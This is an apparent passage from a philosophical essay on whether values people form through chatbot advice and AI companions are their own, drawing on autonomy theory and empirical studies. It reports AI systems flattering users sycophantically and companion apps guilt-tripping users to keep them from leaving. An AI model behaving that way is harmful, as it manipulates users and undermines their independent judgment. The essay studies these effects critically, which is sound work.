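Distorted beliefs are a better comparison because they can count as actual cases without any regret. Approval in those cases stayed above average, and most people in the group the researchers describe kept believing what the chatbot had confirmed.

The regret requirement also helps explain why the December sample contained no actually distorted value judgments. To be counted, a user had to adopt a value, reject it, blame the chatbot and say so before the conversation ended. A woman who realised a year later that she had treated her mother by a chatbot's standards would not count, nor would one who realised it the next day but told only her sister. People who never regret the influence cannot count either, including Travis Tanner, Ruth if her standard follows her attitude,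 and users who stand by their attachment to an AI companion. As with Beth's brainwashers, the test is less able to detect an influence the more completely it succeeds.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that finding no cases does not mean there were none. They compare such users to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship and recognise it only years later, though even this comparison assumes that people eventually find out.

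Researchers could do better by asking users directly instead of waiting for complaints. They could contact a user like Denise after a month, show her the conversation and ask whether she still wants to live by its advice. This would come close to the reflection Christman describes, and it would include people who had never considered whether they regretted anything. It would still miss anyone whose standards for judging the value had changed along with it.

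### A rising trend and what might explain it

Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, although the rate stayed below 10%. The increase was partly due to people rating more conversations about personal matters, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it developed over several months, so the new models cannot fully account for it.

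Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, which is consistent with this last explanation. The trend is worth continuing to measure, but it does not establish that people in general were handing over more of their judgment.

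Approval ratings also matter because developers use human preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will favour and is used to guide training. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to choose among them. This did not much change the share of disempowering replies. Training with such a model might therefore do little to worsen the problem, but it could not be relied on to correct it.

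Developers can reduce flattery more directly. In its later study of personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic reports that after it changed its training data, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. A less sycophantic chatbot might have told Denise that she was being unfair to her boyfriend, but she might have accepted that verdict just as readily.

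### Experiments on moral deference

Conversation records cannot show what users would have concluded without the chatbot. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested this with 165 people at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. Participants considered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. Others heard scripted answers in a robotic voice they believed was an AI's, and for some of these participants the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

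In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers contradicted the ones people normally gave. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the group with the actors averaged 1.12, the group that heard the voice give reasons 1.23, and the group that heard only its answers 1.56. A single supposed AI that gave reasons influenced participants nearly as much as six people who agreed.

The reasons that made such a difference were weak. One was that whether an act is permissible depends on intent and not on outcome, which does not by itself favour either answer. Participants may have responded more to the sound of moral reasoning than to its content. The result may therefore be less encouraging for Dworkin than it seems, even though persuasion by reasons usually leaves people's judgment intact. An experiment that compared good reasons with bad ones could show whether the content mattered.

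People may also defer more readily to an adviser that seems to have no stake. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) points out that people who suspect a speaker of bias may see that speaker's moral argument as an attempt to override their principles. If few people suspect chatbots of bias, that would help explain why users so rarely disputed Claude's verdicts.

A user can accept a chatbot's verdict without acquiring a new value. Teng and colleagues also asked their participants how severely each wrongdoer deserved punishment, and these views changed much less consistently than the ratings of how wrong the acts were. Two weeks later, participants wanted more punishment where the chatbot had argued for strictness, but did not want less where it had argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot's instructions concerned only wrongness. Someone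 who had become more forgiving in general would probably have wanted milder punishments too. Denise may likewise have accepted one judgment about one boyfriend without coming to care less about patience.

### Are values found or made?

Sharma and colleagues treat values as something "each person must discover for themselves". They draw on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore his clients' ability to sense what mattered to them and act on it. They therefore think a chatbot risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, even if its intentions are good. Treating values this way has a practical advantage, because a company that does so does not have to decide which values everyone should have.

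But people can only discover a value they already have. Denise may never have had to choose between patience and self-respect before Tuesday. If she had no settled ranking of the two, there was no authentic ranking for the chatbot's verdict to depart from or for her regret on Thursday to reveal. The research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that this is common, since weak preferences often form as people choose. Sharma and colleagues may not mean "discover" quite literally. They also call values "participatory", and people do say that they discovered what they thought by talking it over.

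If conversations partly form people's values, the exemption for values someone already held becomes hard to apply. The man with the job offer may have always wanted his evenings with his daughters, or he may have begun to treat them as decisive when the chatbot asked what was bothering him, and the transcript would look the same in both cases. A rating of "none" would not show that the chatbot had no influence. The researchers give that rating to a chatbot that asks a user what matters most to her in a friendship. Yet in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots instructed not to advocate any value still briefly shifted people's priorities.

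Regret would also mean something different. When Denise says "it wasn't me", she would be partly deciding what sort of person to be from now on, and only partly reporting what she had valued all along, so her words would be weaker evidence of what she valued on Tuesday. Christman could still give them authority, because he thinks people get to decide what they are committed to.

The measure of potential holds up better, because a transcript shows who is making the judgments even if the user had no settled values beforehand. A user who argues with the advice, tries it on other cases and rejects half of it has done more to form the resulting value than one who accepts each verdict. The ratings already reflect some of this, since the researchers look for delegation and for signs that users push back. They are less sensitive to who set the terms of the discussion. Denise could have argued with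 the chatbot for an hour about whether self-respect should come before patience without noticing that the chatbot had framed the issue that way.

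## People who stand by their attachment to an AI companion

Denise disowned a chatbot's judgment within two days of acting on it, but other people learn a good deal about how a chatbot has influenced them without disowning anything. The clearest examples are users who grow attached to an AI companion and still defend the attachment after the companion's maker changes or withdraws it.

### Replika and GPT-4o

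In 2023 the companion app Replika removed a feature that let users role-play sex with their chatbots. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, cites research in which users described the change as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company.

Lai's own study concerns August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and took the older GPT-4o away from most users. Over nine days, 381 accounts on the social network X posted 1,482 English messages under the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% of the messages expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", and another wrote that "The Human-AI connection is not a bug."

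OpenAI restored the model within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) describes Rae, one of the users who stood to lose a companion. She had turned to ChatGPT for advice on diet and skincare after a difficult divorce, and fell in love with a chatbot called Barry.

By then, a user who followed the news could have known a lot about the product. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update that coincided with Travis Tanner's conversion, and had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. It also reports that the head of ChatGPT had confirmed that the software could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

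Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and sorted them with a language model. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 29% cited users' rights and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. About 8% of the classifiable posts dealt mainly with how OpenAI's routing and safety settings had changed the model, so some users had evidently studied it closely. But these totals do not show how much any one user knew, and people who had come to regret their attachment had little reason to post under that hashtag.

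### How the attachments form

Two randomised trials provide the best evidence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of an openly available language model by strengthening or weakening one pattern in its internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation.

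Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, because a person can keep wanting something she enjoys less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured both. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Those who had used a warm version were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future by the end of the month, although the warmth had made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health.

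In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, whereas 45% came to both want and like it more. The researchers estimate that the first group gained one person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who also talked about personal matters instead of politics. A moderately warm version produced the strongest attachments, and typical models released in 2025 were close to that level of warmth.

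These attachments were mild. On average, participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access, so part of the increase may have been a reaction to losing it.

Some companion apps also put pressure on users who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user and say goodbye 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37% of their replies, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

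De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to add one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after this reply, and anger helped to explain why they answered the pushier ones. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving.

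The experiment shows that an app can keep people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable for them. It does not show that these tactics create attachments, because it measured how long people kept talking and how many messages they sent.

### Knowing the history and keeping the attachment

Suppose a widow called Maureen has talked every evening for a year to an AI companion named Finn. She knows that Finn is a language model and that its maker tuned it to be warm because users rated warm replies highly. She has noticed that whenever she says goodnight, Finn replies that it has just remembered something to tell her. She has read about the experiments. She still wants Finn in her life, and says she would be sorry if she ever stopped caring about it.

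Maureen passes Frankfurt's test for the same reason as the willing addict. She would pass even if she enjoyed the evenings less than she used to, because Frankfurt requires her to endorse what moves her, which she can do without enjoying it. A man may find it harder every year to visit his mother as her dementia gets worse, and still be wholehearted about going. Similarly, some of the people in Kirk's trial who wanted the AI more and liked it less may have resented its pull, as the unwilling addict does, and others may have been content with it. We can't distinguish the two groups by whether they were sad at parting from the AI.

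Under Dworkin's 1981 formula, Maureen's independence depends on whether Finn's tactics helped to produce her approval of Finn. If they only kept her up ten minutes later, they didn't affect her judgment. If she came to approve of Finn because those extra minutes gradually crowded out everyone she might have compared it with, she is less independent than she thinks. Knowing about the tactics doesn't settle the matter, because people can evidently recognise a manipulative tactic without minding it much. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people read a short exchange with an imaginary companion app. They rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it made them no more likely to say they would leave the app or warn others about it.

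Christman's theory gives great weight to whether a person minds how she came to have an attachment. Maureen admits the influence and accepts the result, whereas many of the people who wrote with a biased assistant denied that it had affected them and so never considered whether they accepted the effect. She has a fair description of how her attachment arose, she does not feel constrained by it, and it has a place in her account of her life since her husband died. She therefore passes Christman's test unless something is distorting her reflection, and anyone who denies that the attachment is hers has to say what the distortion is.

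### Whether dependence distorts reflection

Dependence is the obvious candidate for a distorting influence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. On this view, the #keep4o protests were partly a product of GPT-4o itself. That may well be true, but people in every close bond resist its ending. If we treated Maureen's willingness to defend Finn as proof of distortion, nobody who stood by an attachment could pass the test for autonomy.

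Christman's own idea of a distorting factor, as something that guarantees a particular result, is more useful here. Dependence would distort Maureen's reflection if she would accept Finn's history whatever it contained. To test this, suppose someone told her that Finn's maker had sold her confidences to advertisers, or that Finn had lied to her about her sister. She might stay attached, as parents do to children who steal from them, but she ought to be able to take in the news and think worse of Finn. If she could not consider it, we could learn very little from her calm acceptance of the real history.

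The timing of the question also matters, because someone who defends her companion in the week its maker shuts it down may be defending her right to choose as much as the companion. Psychologists call this resistance to losing a choice "reactance", and Lai found signs of it in the protests. Claims about users' rights appeared in 52% of the posts that used words such as "forced", compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. The comparison is rough, since only 31 posts used words such as "forced".

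Asking Maureen after a month without Finn would create the opposite problem. If she then said it had only been a bit of fun, she might be seeing more clearly, or she might be consoling herself, like the fox in the fable who decides he never wanted the grapes he cannot reach. Christman requires reflection under varied conditions, which suggests asking her twice, once while her access is secure and once after a break that she knows is temporary.

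The evidence does not justify presuming that users like Maureen are clinically dependent. Dolan (2026) reports a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Grief is also weak evidence of dependence. A psychologist interviewed by Fortune (2026) expected some users to mourn GPT-4o as they would a close friend, and people do not usually treat mourning a friend as evidence that the friendship was an illness.

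### Choosing to be changed

Some users seek out influence, and Christman's argument against lists of forbidden processes applies to them. If a woman whose values are her own understands what a process does and decides it is the best way to become who she wants to be, the change comes from her own judgment.

Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* describes a woman who chose part of the influence on her. Ayrin, who was married and studying for nursing exams, told ChatGPT to respond as her boyfriend and to be "dominant, possessive". She named him Leo. De Freitas and colleagues tested coercive chatbot replies, including one in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." An app that adds that line to keep people online is manipulating them, but from Leo it might be what Ayrin had asked for. A rule against the words themselves would treat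 both cases alike, as Christman's argument predicts. Ayrin had asked for Leo to speak a certain way, but it is less clear that she had also chosen to spend up to 56 hours a week with him, and she eventually left him.

Unlike Ayrin, who only wanted a boyfriend, Owen, an imaginary estate agent, wants a chatbot to change his values. He is ashamed of envying his richer friends, so he tells it to spend ten minutes every morning making him care less about money. He lets it use whatever works, including flattery, repetition and mentions of his late father. Six months later he cares much less about money and is glad of the change.

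Owen passes Frankfurt's test because he is satisfied with his new value. Dworkin would hesitate over the methods, although Owen chose them while his judgment was his own, as Odysseus did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. On Christman's test, the value is Owen's if he can look back on those mornings without wanting to reject how they changed him. Owen also meets the condition that Beth failed, because he accepted the method of change beforehand.

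Owen gave the chatbot permission only to make him care less about money. If he also comes to care less about his friends, because most of them are rich, the chatbot has changed something he never agreed to change, and it is hard to limit the effects of flattery and repetition to one value. It would not help if he had also told the chatbot to make sure he never doubted the result, because that would distort his later reflection. The argument therefore shows that no process disqualifies every value it produces, but not that a value is one's own whenever one chose the process.

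The wish to be changed may itself come from earlier influence. In Kirk's trial, a month with a warm version of the AI raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100. Christman's argument concerns someone who *autonomously* wants the process, so we first have to test whether the wish is autonomous. This is easy for Owen, whose shame began before he used the chatbot. It would be much harder for a woman who decided, after a year with a companion, to let it change her.

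### Attachments that fit a bad situation

Some philosophers think that Maureen could pass all these tests and still lack autonomy. Natalie Stoljar argued in *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) that preferences based on oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous, however well a woman has reflected on them. If Maureen turned to Finn because she believes that a woman of her age has no business wanting a man, Stoljar would count that belief against the autonomy of her attachment.

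Marina Oshana argues in *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998) that autonomy depends on a person's actual relations with others. On her view, a contented slave does not govern himself, even if he chose slavery freely, because someone else decides how he lives. This view supports one of companion users' complaints, though it might also seem to count against them. Finn's maker can alter or delete Finn without asking Maureen. One user in Lai's study wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". Oshana's theory gives that user a reason to demand more control over the product without giving anyone a reason to take the companion away.

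Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, makes a narrower claim about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have, as the fox does when it loses interest in grapes it can't reach. Enoch argues that such a preference is deficient in autonomy if injustice helped to cause it. He also writes about non-alienation, but in a more objective sense than Christman. For Enoch, a decision is a person's own to the extent that her deep commitments determine it, and only some commitments count, so she can be alienated without feeling alienated.

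Not every lonely person's attachment to an AI companion is an adaptive preference. Someone who talks to a chatbot while still hoping for friends is making do. A user of the Chinese network Xiaohongshu, quoted in Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, is closer to the fox in the sour grapes fable, having come to prefer GPT-4o to people. The user explained that even people who care get tired: "I can occasionally see fatigue in their eyes."

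Two hypothetical men have stopped wanting human friends and are happy with their chatbots. One works alone at a remote weather station, and the other lives in a city where his neighbours shun him because of his race. On Enoch's view, only the second man's preference has the autonomy deficit, even if both men feel the same and give the same reasons. This explains why the neighbours could not excuse themselves by pointing out how happy he is with his chatbot, although it looks strange as a claim about the two men's minds.

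Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, objects to the family of theories that includes Frankfurt's, Dworkin's and Christman's. Knutzen thinks autonomy requires a capacity to recognise and respond to genuine reasons. This requirement does not rule out any particular choice. Adam and Eve could eat the fruit autonomously, as long as they could appreciate the reasons for and against eating it.

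Knutzen argues that the other theories treat facts and values differently for no good reason. Christman would not trust Maureen's verdict if she believed that Finn was a man in Dublin, since she would have the history wrong. Yet he would trust it if she could not see anything valuable in a friend who sometimes needs something from her. In both cases, she judges Finn without understanding what she has. Christman could reply that the test is supposed to protect her values, whereas a false belief about Finn keeps her from applying them. This is reasonable, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks that people can be mistaken about values too.

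Maureen might still meet Knutzen's standard, because after thirty years of marriage to a man with many needs, she may know exactly what she is giving up.

### Who gets to overrule her

Proceduralists reply that someone has to decide which reasons are genuine and which norms are oppressive, and that it will often be someone other than Maureen. This has already happened in China, where rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid providers of humanlike AI to induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. On the same day, at least two major platforms removed the companions that users had built. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) describes Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and used to talk to her companion, Ai Rui, after finishing work at nearly one in the morning. Her last message, asking Ai Rui to wait for her to come home,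 did not go through.

Other users protested, but many avoided the word "love". They said they were not emotionally dependent and were only defending their digital intellectual property. When an official standard treats a value as a symptom, people have a reason to hide it, which makes it harder to learn what they care about and whether they would stand by it.

Substantive theorists can answer that judging someone's autonomy is different from interfering with her. Knutzen denies that a theory based on reasons must lead to troubling politics. Enoch separates non-alienation from sovereignty, which means having the last word. A woman whose preference has an autonomy deficit may still be entitled to it. But he also holds that the deficit affects the strength of the reasons against interference. If so, the judgment gives outsiders some licence to interfere, and proceduralists are right to ask who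 will make it.

Deferring to people also has a drawback. Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but thought the state should leave it alone, because the women had entered into it voluntarily. Enoch calls this a failure, since Mill never asked what had shaped their will. Christman does ask, so his theory is more demanding than Mill's remark. But once a woman knows what shaped her will and accepts it, Christman has no further grounds for saying that her values are not her own, however unjust the history was.

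A friend who worries that Maureen's attachment to Finn, her AI companion, is bad for her can say so, and can tell her to see more of her sister, without first proving that the attachment belongs to Finn's maker rather than to her.

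## A whole population using the same few models

Maureen's friend can question her attachment to Finn partly because the friend does not share it. Such outside views become scarcer if the same few AI models influence nearly everyone, including the friend. So far, the evidence that people are becoming more alike is stronger for how they write and speak than for what they value.

### Writing and speech

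Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some people in each country wrote without AI, and the rest had autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers did not instruct the model to be American, but the first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

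The suggestions made the two countries' essays more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Software trained to guess a writer's country was right about 91% of the time when people had written alone and 84% when they had used AI. For the emails, which mention few dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, so the suggestions had affected style as well as subject matter. AI shifted Indians' writing towards the way Americans write unaided more than it shifted Americans' writing towards that of Indians, though both effects were small.

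One Indian who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family. Another, who saw the suggestions, mentioned no goddess and ended with a time "filled with happiness and warmth". This is a difference in expression, and someone who accepts a bland sentence about Diwali may worship Lakshmi that evening as devoutly as ever. Participants filled in a short values questionnaire after writing, but Agarwal and colleagues used it to check that Indians and Americans differed. To learn whether the suggestions affected participants' values, they would have had to compare the answers of those who saw suggestions with those who did not.

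*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines unscripted talk in about 825,000 podcast episodes, because people are less likely in conversation than in writing to use a suggested word without making it part of their vocabulary. The study estimated how often speakers would have used a word if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, based on other words with similar usage before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused, about 44% more often than estimated.

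The team also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. These results also concern expression, since people's values don't depend on which synonym they use.

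### Moving together without becoming alike

Values are harder to study. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes a fear of "value homogenization", in which AI models consistently amplify some values and suppress others. The models do seem similar. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten of them with 47 people and found that the people's values varied widely, while the models' answers barely differed. Yet on average the models ranked values almost exactly as the people did. A model can therefore give answers close to the human average and still be a poor substitute for a group of people who disagree.

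That does not show that users adopt the models' values. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots from three companies briefly shifted people's priorities, all in nearly the same direction. But there was no sign that participants came to agree about which values matter most, or that their advice to people with dilemmas became more alike. People's priorities can shift in the same direction without becoming more similar, just as children who each grow two centimetres still differ in height as much as before.

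The one exception was that by the last task, when the average shift had almost disappeared, people who had talked to a chatbot differed less from one another in how *strongly* they favoured some values over others. It is unclear what this means or whether it lasts. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest convergence.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* reports larger changes, in people's moral standards. Participants who interacted with a model built around moral duties became more inclined to judge by duties than a control group, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Those who interacted with a model built around good consequences became more inclined to judge by consequences, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If half a country used each model, the moral standards of the two halves would presumably diverge. Widespread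 use of AI should therefore make people's values more alike only if the models shift those values in similar directions.

These experiments show convergence in expression and shifts in values, but they have not yet shown convergence in values.

### Hearing one's own opinion back

Meera, an imaginary pharmacist in Pune, has begun to think that grown children owe their parents less than her family believes. She tells a chatbot so, as do thousands of other users. The company trains its next model partly on their conversations, and the new model is a little more sympathetic to this view. Meera takes its agreement as a second opinion, although the model learned the view partly from her. She becomes more confident and tells the chatbot so, and the model after that learns from those conversations.

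Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this loop mathematically. A group of people and one AI adviser try to estimate some quantity. Each person makes observations of her own and reports what she believes. The AI combines these reports and sends the result back to everyone, and people treat it as independent evidence. Everyone in the model gives other people's beliefs a weight, where 0 means ignoring a belief and 1 means taking it as seriously as one's own. The outcome depends on a product:

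*number of people × weight the AI gives each person × weight each person gives the AI*

If the product is below 1, the new observations eventually outweigh the recycled confidence and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, that confidence grows faster than the new evidence, and the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. It won't necessarily happen with 100 million people, because the weight given to each opinion tends to fall as a group grows.

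Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played the people, and the copies' opinions converged. No humans took part, so the simulations illustrate the mechanism but cannot measure its strength in real life.

The quantity in the mathematical model has a correct value, but there may be no correct answer to how much Meera owes her parents. She can still be mistaken about how much support her view has. Christman's test requires an adequate history of her view, which would have to include the fact that her adviser had partly been repeating what she and people like her had told it.

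### Reflecting with shaped standards

Some years later, Meera is certain that her career should come before her parents' wishes. To apply Christman's test, we tell her how AI helped form this conviction and ask her to think it over.

She judges what we tell her by standards that chatbots have also strengthened, such as the belief that an adult should live for herself. She describes her past in words like "boundaries" and "guilt trip", which she and her friends picked up from chatbots. Those words make her mother's weekly phone calls sound like an imposition, though her grandmother might have called them affection. She asks her brother and a counsellor for advice, but both use the same models. She concludes that the conviction is her own. She may be right, but if AI has shaped everything she used to check it, she would probably have reached the same conclusion if she were wrong.

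Ruth also judged her new attitude to privacy by a standard that had changed along with it. But her brother, who remembered what she used to be like and had not changed himself, could have told her she had become careless. Meera's brother, however, has changed in the same way she has.

Christman rejected lifelong coherence as a test of autonomy because someone could manipulate a person's entire life in a coherent way. The same objection seems to apply to his later test, which depends partly on whether a value fits into an acceptable life story, because a woman who had been manipulated all her life could still tell such a story.

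Christman might reply that Meera was not manipulated, because nobody planned what happened to her. But his test depends on how she would respond to her history, and unplanned influence can affect that response as thoroughly as deliberate manipulation can. He could also appeal to his condition that nothing distorts her reflection, but to show a distortion we would need some idea of what she would have concluded without it, and nobody around her can tell us that.

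His objection therefore counts against his own test when an influence has affected every standard a person could use to judge that influence. Most replies to the problem are about how often this happens, which is a separate question.

### The village priest

Culture has always supplied people with standards, words and advisers. A girl in a medieval village learned what to admire from one priest and a few dozen neighbours who agreed with him. If shared influences make reflection worthless, hardly anyone in history has had values of their own.

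One answer is that AI is different because a few companies control it and can change overnight what a model tells hundreds of millions of people. That is a good reason to worry about the companies' power, but a weaker reason to doubt that their users' values are their own, since a bishop could also replace the priest. A better answer is that most people today hear from sources that disagree, such as a devout aunt and a sceptical teacher, and can use what they learn from one to judge the other. They would lose some of that ability if the aunt and the teacher both came to rely on the same chatbot. But the village girl never had sources that disagreed, and few would conclude that her faith was not her own.

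The comparison with culture is a better defense of the girl than of Christman's test. Suppose the priest in the next village altered all his stories so that no character ever had a good reason to doubt. People in both villages would approve of their faith on reflection, using the standards they grew up with. If the test cannot distinguish the two villages, pointing out that culture also shapes people does not help us decide which one a population of chatbot users resembles.

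### Standards that can turn on their source

Christman's test allows outside influences to shape a person's values, as long as she would not be alienated from those values on reflection. The objection to his test therefore has to be that Meera's reflection could not have led her to reject her standards, not merely that AI shaped them.

People have often used part of what they were taught to reject another part, as when Christian abolitionists appealed to the Bible against slaveholders who also quoted it. Meera's chatbot may have encouraged her to think for herself, and that lesson might well lead her to resent how much the chatbot has influenced her.

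The later history of "delve" suggests that many people can react against an influence at once. Once newspapers and social media had made the word notorious as a sign of AI writing, podcast speakers used it less. In science and technology podcasts, its use eventually fell to about 15% below the level Yakura and colleagues would have expected without ChatGPT. They suggest that speakers avoided it because it had begun to sound inauthentic. This loosely resembles what Christman means by repudiating something on learning its history, but OpenAI had also made its newer models use the word less, and people may drop a word just to avoid embarrassment. Other words that ChatGPT favoured, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than before.

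This reply works as long as AI has shaped only some of a population's standards. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment still disagreed about which values matter most, so each could have met people who judged by different standards. The reply would fail if all of a population's standards had moved together, and people in that population might not be able to tell that this had happened.

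### A month without AI, or with another model

Christman requires reflection "over a variety of conditions", and AI use could be one of the conditions we vary. Meera might, for example, spend a month without chatbots before answering. This would reveal any influence that depends on continued use, like the brief shift in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. It would be less likely to reveal a standard she has already absorbed, just as a man who leaves the Catholic Church may keep a Catholic's sense of guilt. She would also still talk to people who use AI. In Yakura and colleagues' simple simulation of a social network, a well-connected source spread a new word even to people who had no direct contact with the source.

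She could try a different model instead, but the leading ones may be too similar to give her an independent second opinion. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots from three companies moved people in nearly the same direction, and the ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* gave similar answers.

Models built on different principles would give a better test. Meera could discuss her parents with one that emphasises duty and another that emphasises consequences. If she kept her conviction after both conversations, that would be some evidence that it does not depend on which model she consults. If she agreed with whichever model she had talked to last, that would show that her conviction is less settled than she thinks, but not which version of it is hers.

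Someone also has to choose the models, and a different choice might change the result. It would help to include sources that no AI company has influenced, such as her grandmother's letters or novels from before chatbots existed. These have biases too, but different ones. For Ellen, the nurse who grew up as a Methodist, it seemed enough to imagine her reflecting in different moods and different company. When an influence has reached nearly everyone, Christman's requirement would have to cover a variety of advisers and vocabularies as well.

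### AI that asks questions

Meera might also reflect with an AI's help. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes systems that question their users as Socrates did. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is any true belief with a good justification. Her tutor asks whether a man knows the time if he looks at his watch at noon and correctly believes that it is noon, without realising that the watch has stopped. Most people say no, and change their minds about what knowledge is. Koralus argues that the student owns this new view, even though the question came from someone else, because she changed her mind using her own judgment.

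For Koralus, a judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning) if a person would keep it no matter which appropriate questions she considered. She need not have considered any of them yet, so the idea is close to Christman's hypothetical reflection. In one of Koralus's examples, a hurried customer usually orders fish and vegetables, and would make the same choice after thinking it over. A food app shows him a banner of the day's most popular dishes, and he orders one for fear of missing out. Everything on the banner may be true, but he would not keep his choice if he considered further questions.

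Koralus wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor. A tutor's own opinions influence which questions she raises, but her job is to make sure the student has faced the important ones, whether or not the student's answers match hers.

Asking questions does not guarantee this. "Why do you let your mother control you?" assumes that she does, and Koralus concedes that a sophist can resemble a philosopher. For Christman, a distorting factor guarantees a particular result, so we could tell the two apart by checking whether the user's answers affect the conclusion. Suppose one woman tells the AI that she misses her parents and another that she dreads their calls. If the AI leads both women to conclude that they should move away, it is distorting their reflection.

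It is harder to judge a helper that listens to people's answers but influences them through its choice of questions. The chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues acted a little like tutors, so the common shift in participants' priorities may look like distortion. But participants who talked to a chatbot spent nearly four minutes longer on that part of the study than those who read a fixed text. People who think longer about a dilemma may come to care more about personal goals even without AI. If so, the shift came from reflection rather than from distortion by the chatbots. To find out, researchers could give a comparison group the same extra time with pen and paper.

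A widely used AI tutor can also lead many people to overlook the same questions. When different people discussed the same dilemma with the same chatbot, its replies had an average similarity of about 0.89, compared with about 0.5 for the people's own messages. Human tutors overlook questions too, but different tutors overlook different ones. If a popular AI tutor's replies always leave out the question of whether a daughter might *want* to look after her parents, millions of users may not consider it, and few of their friends will be able to point it out.

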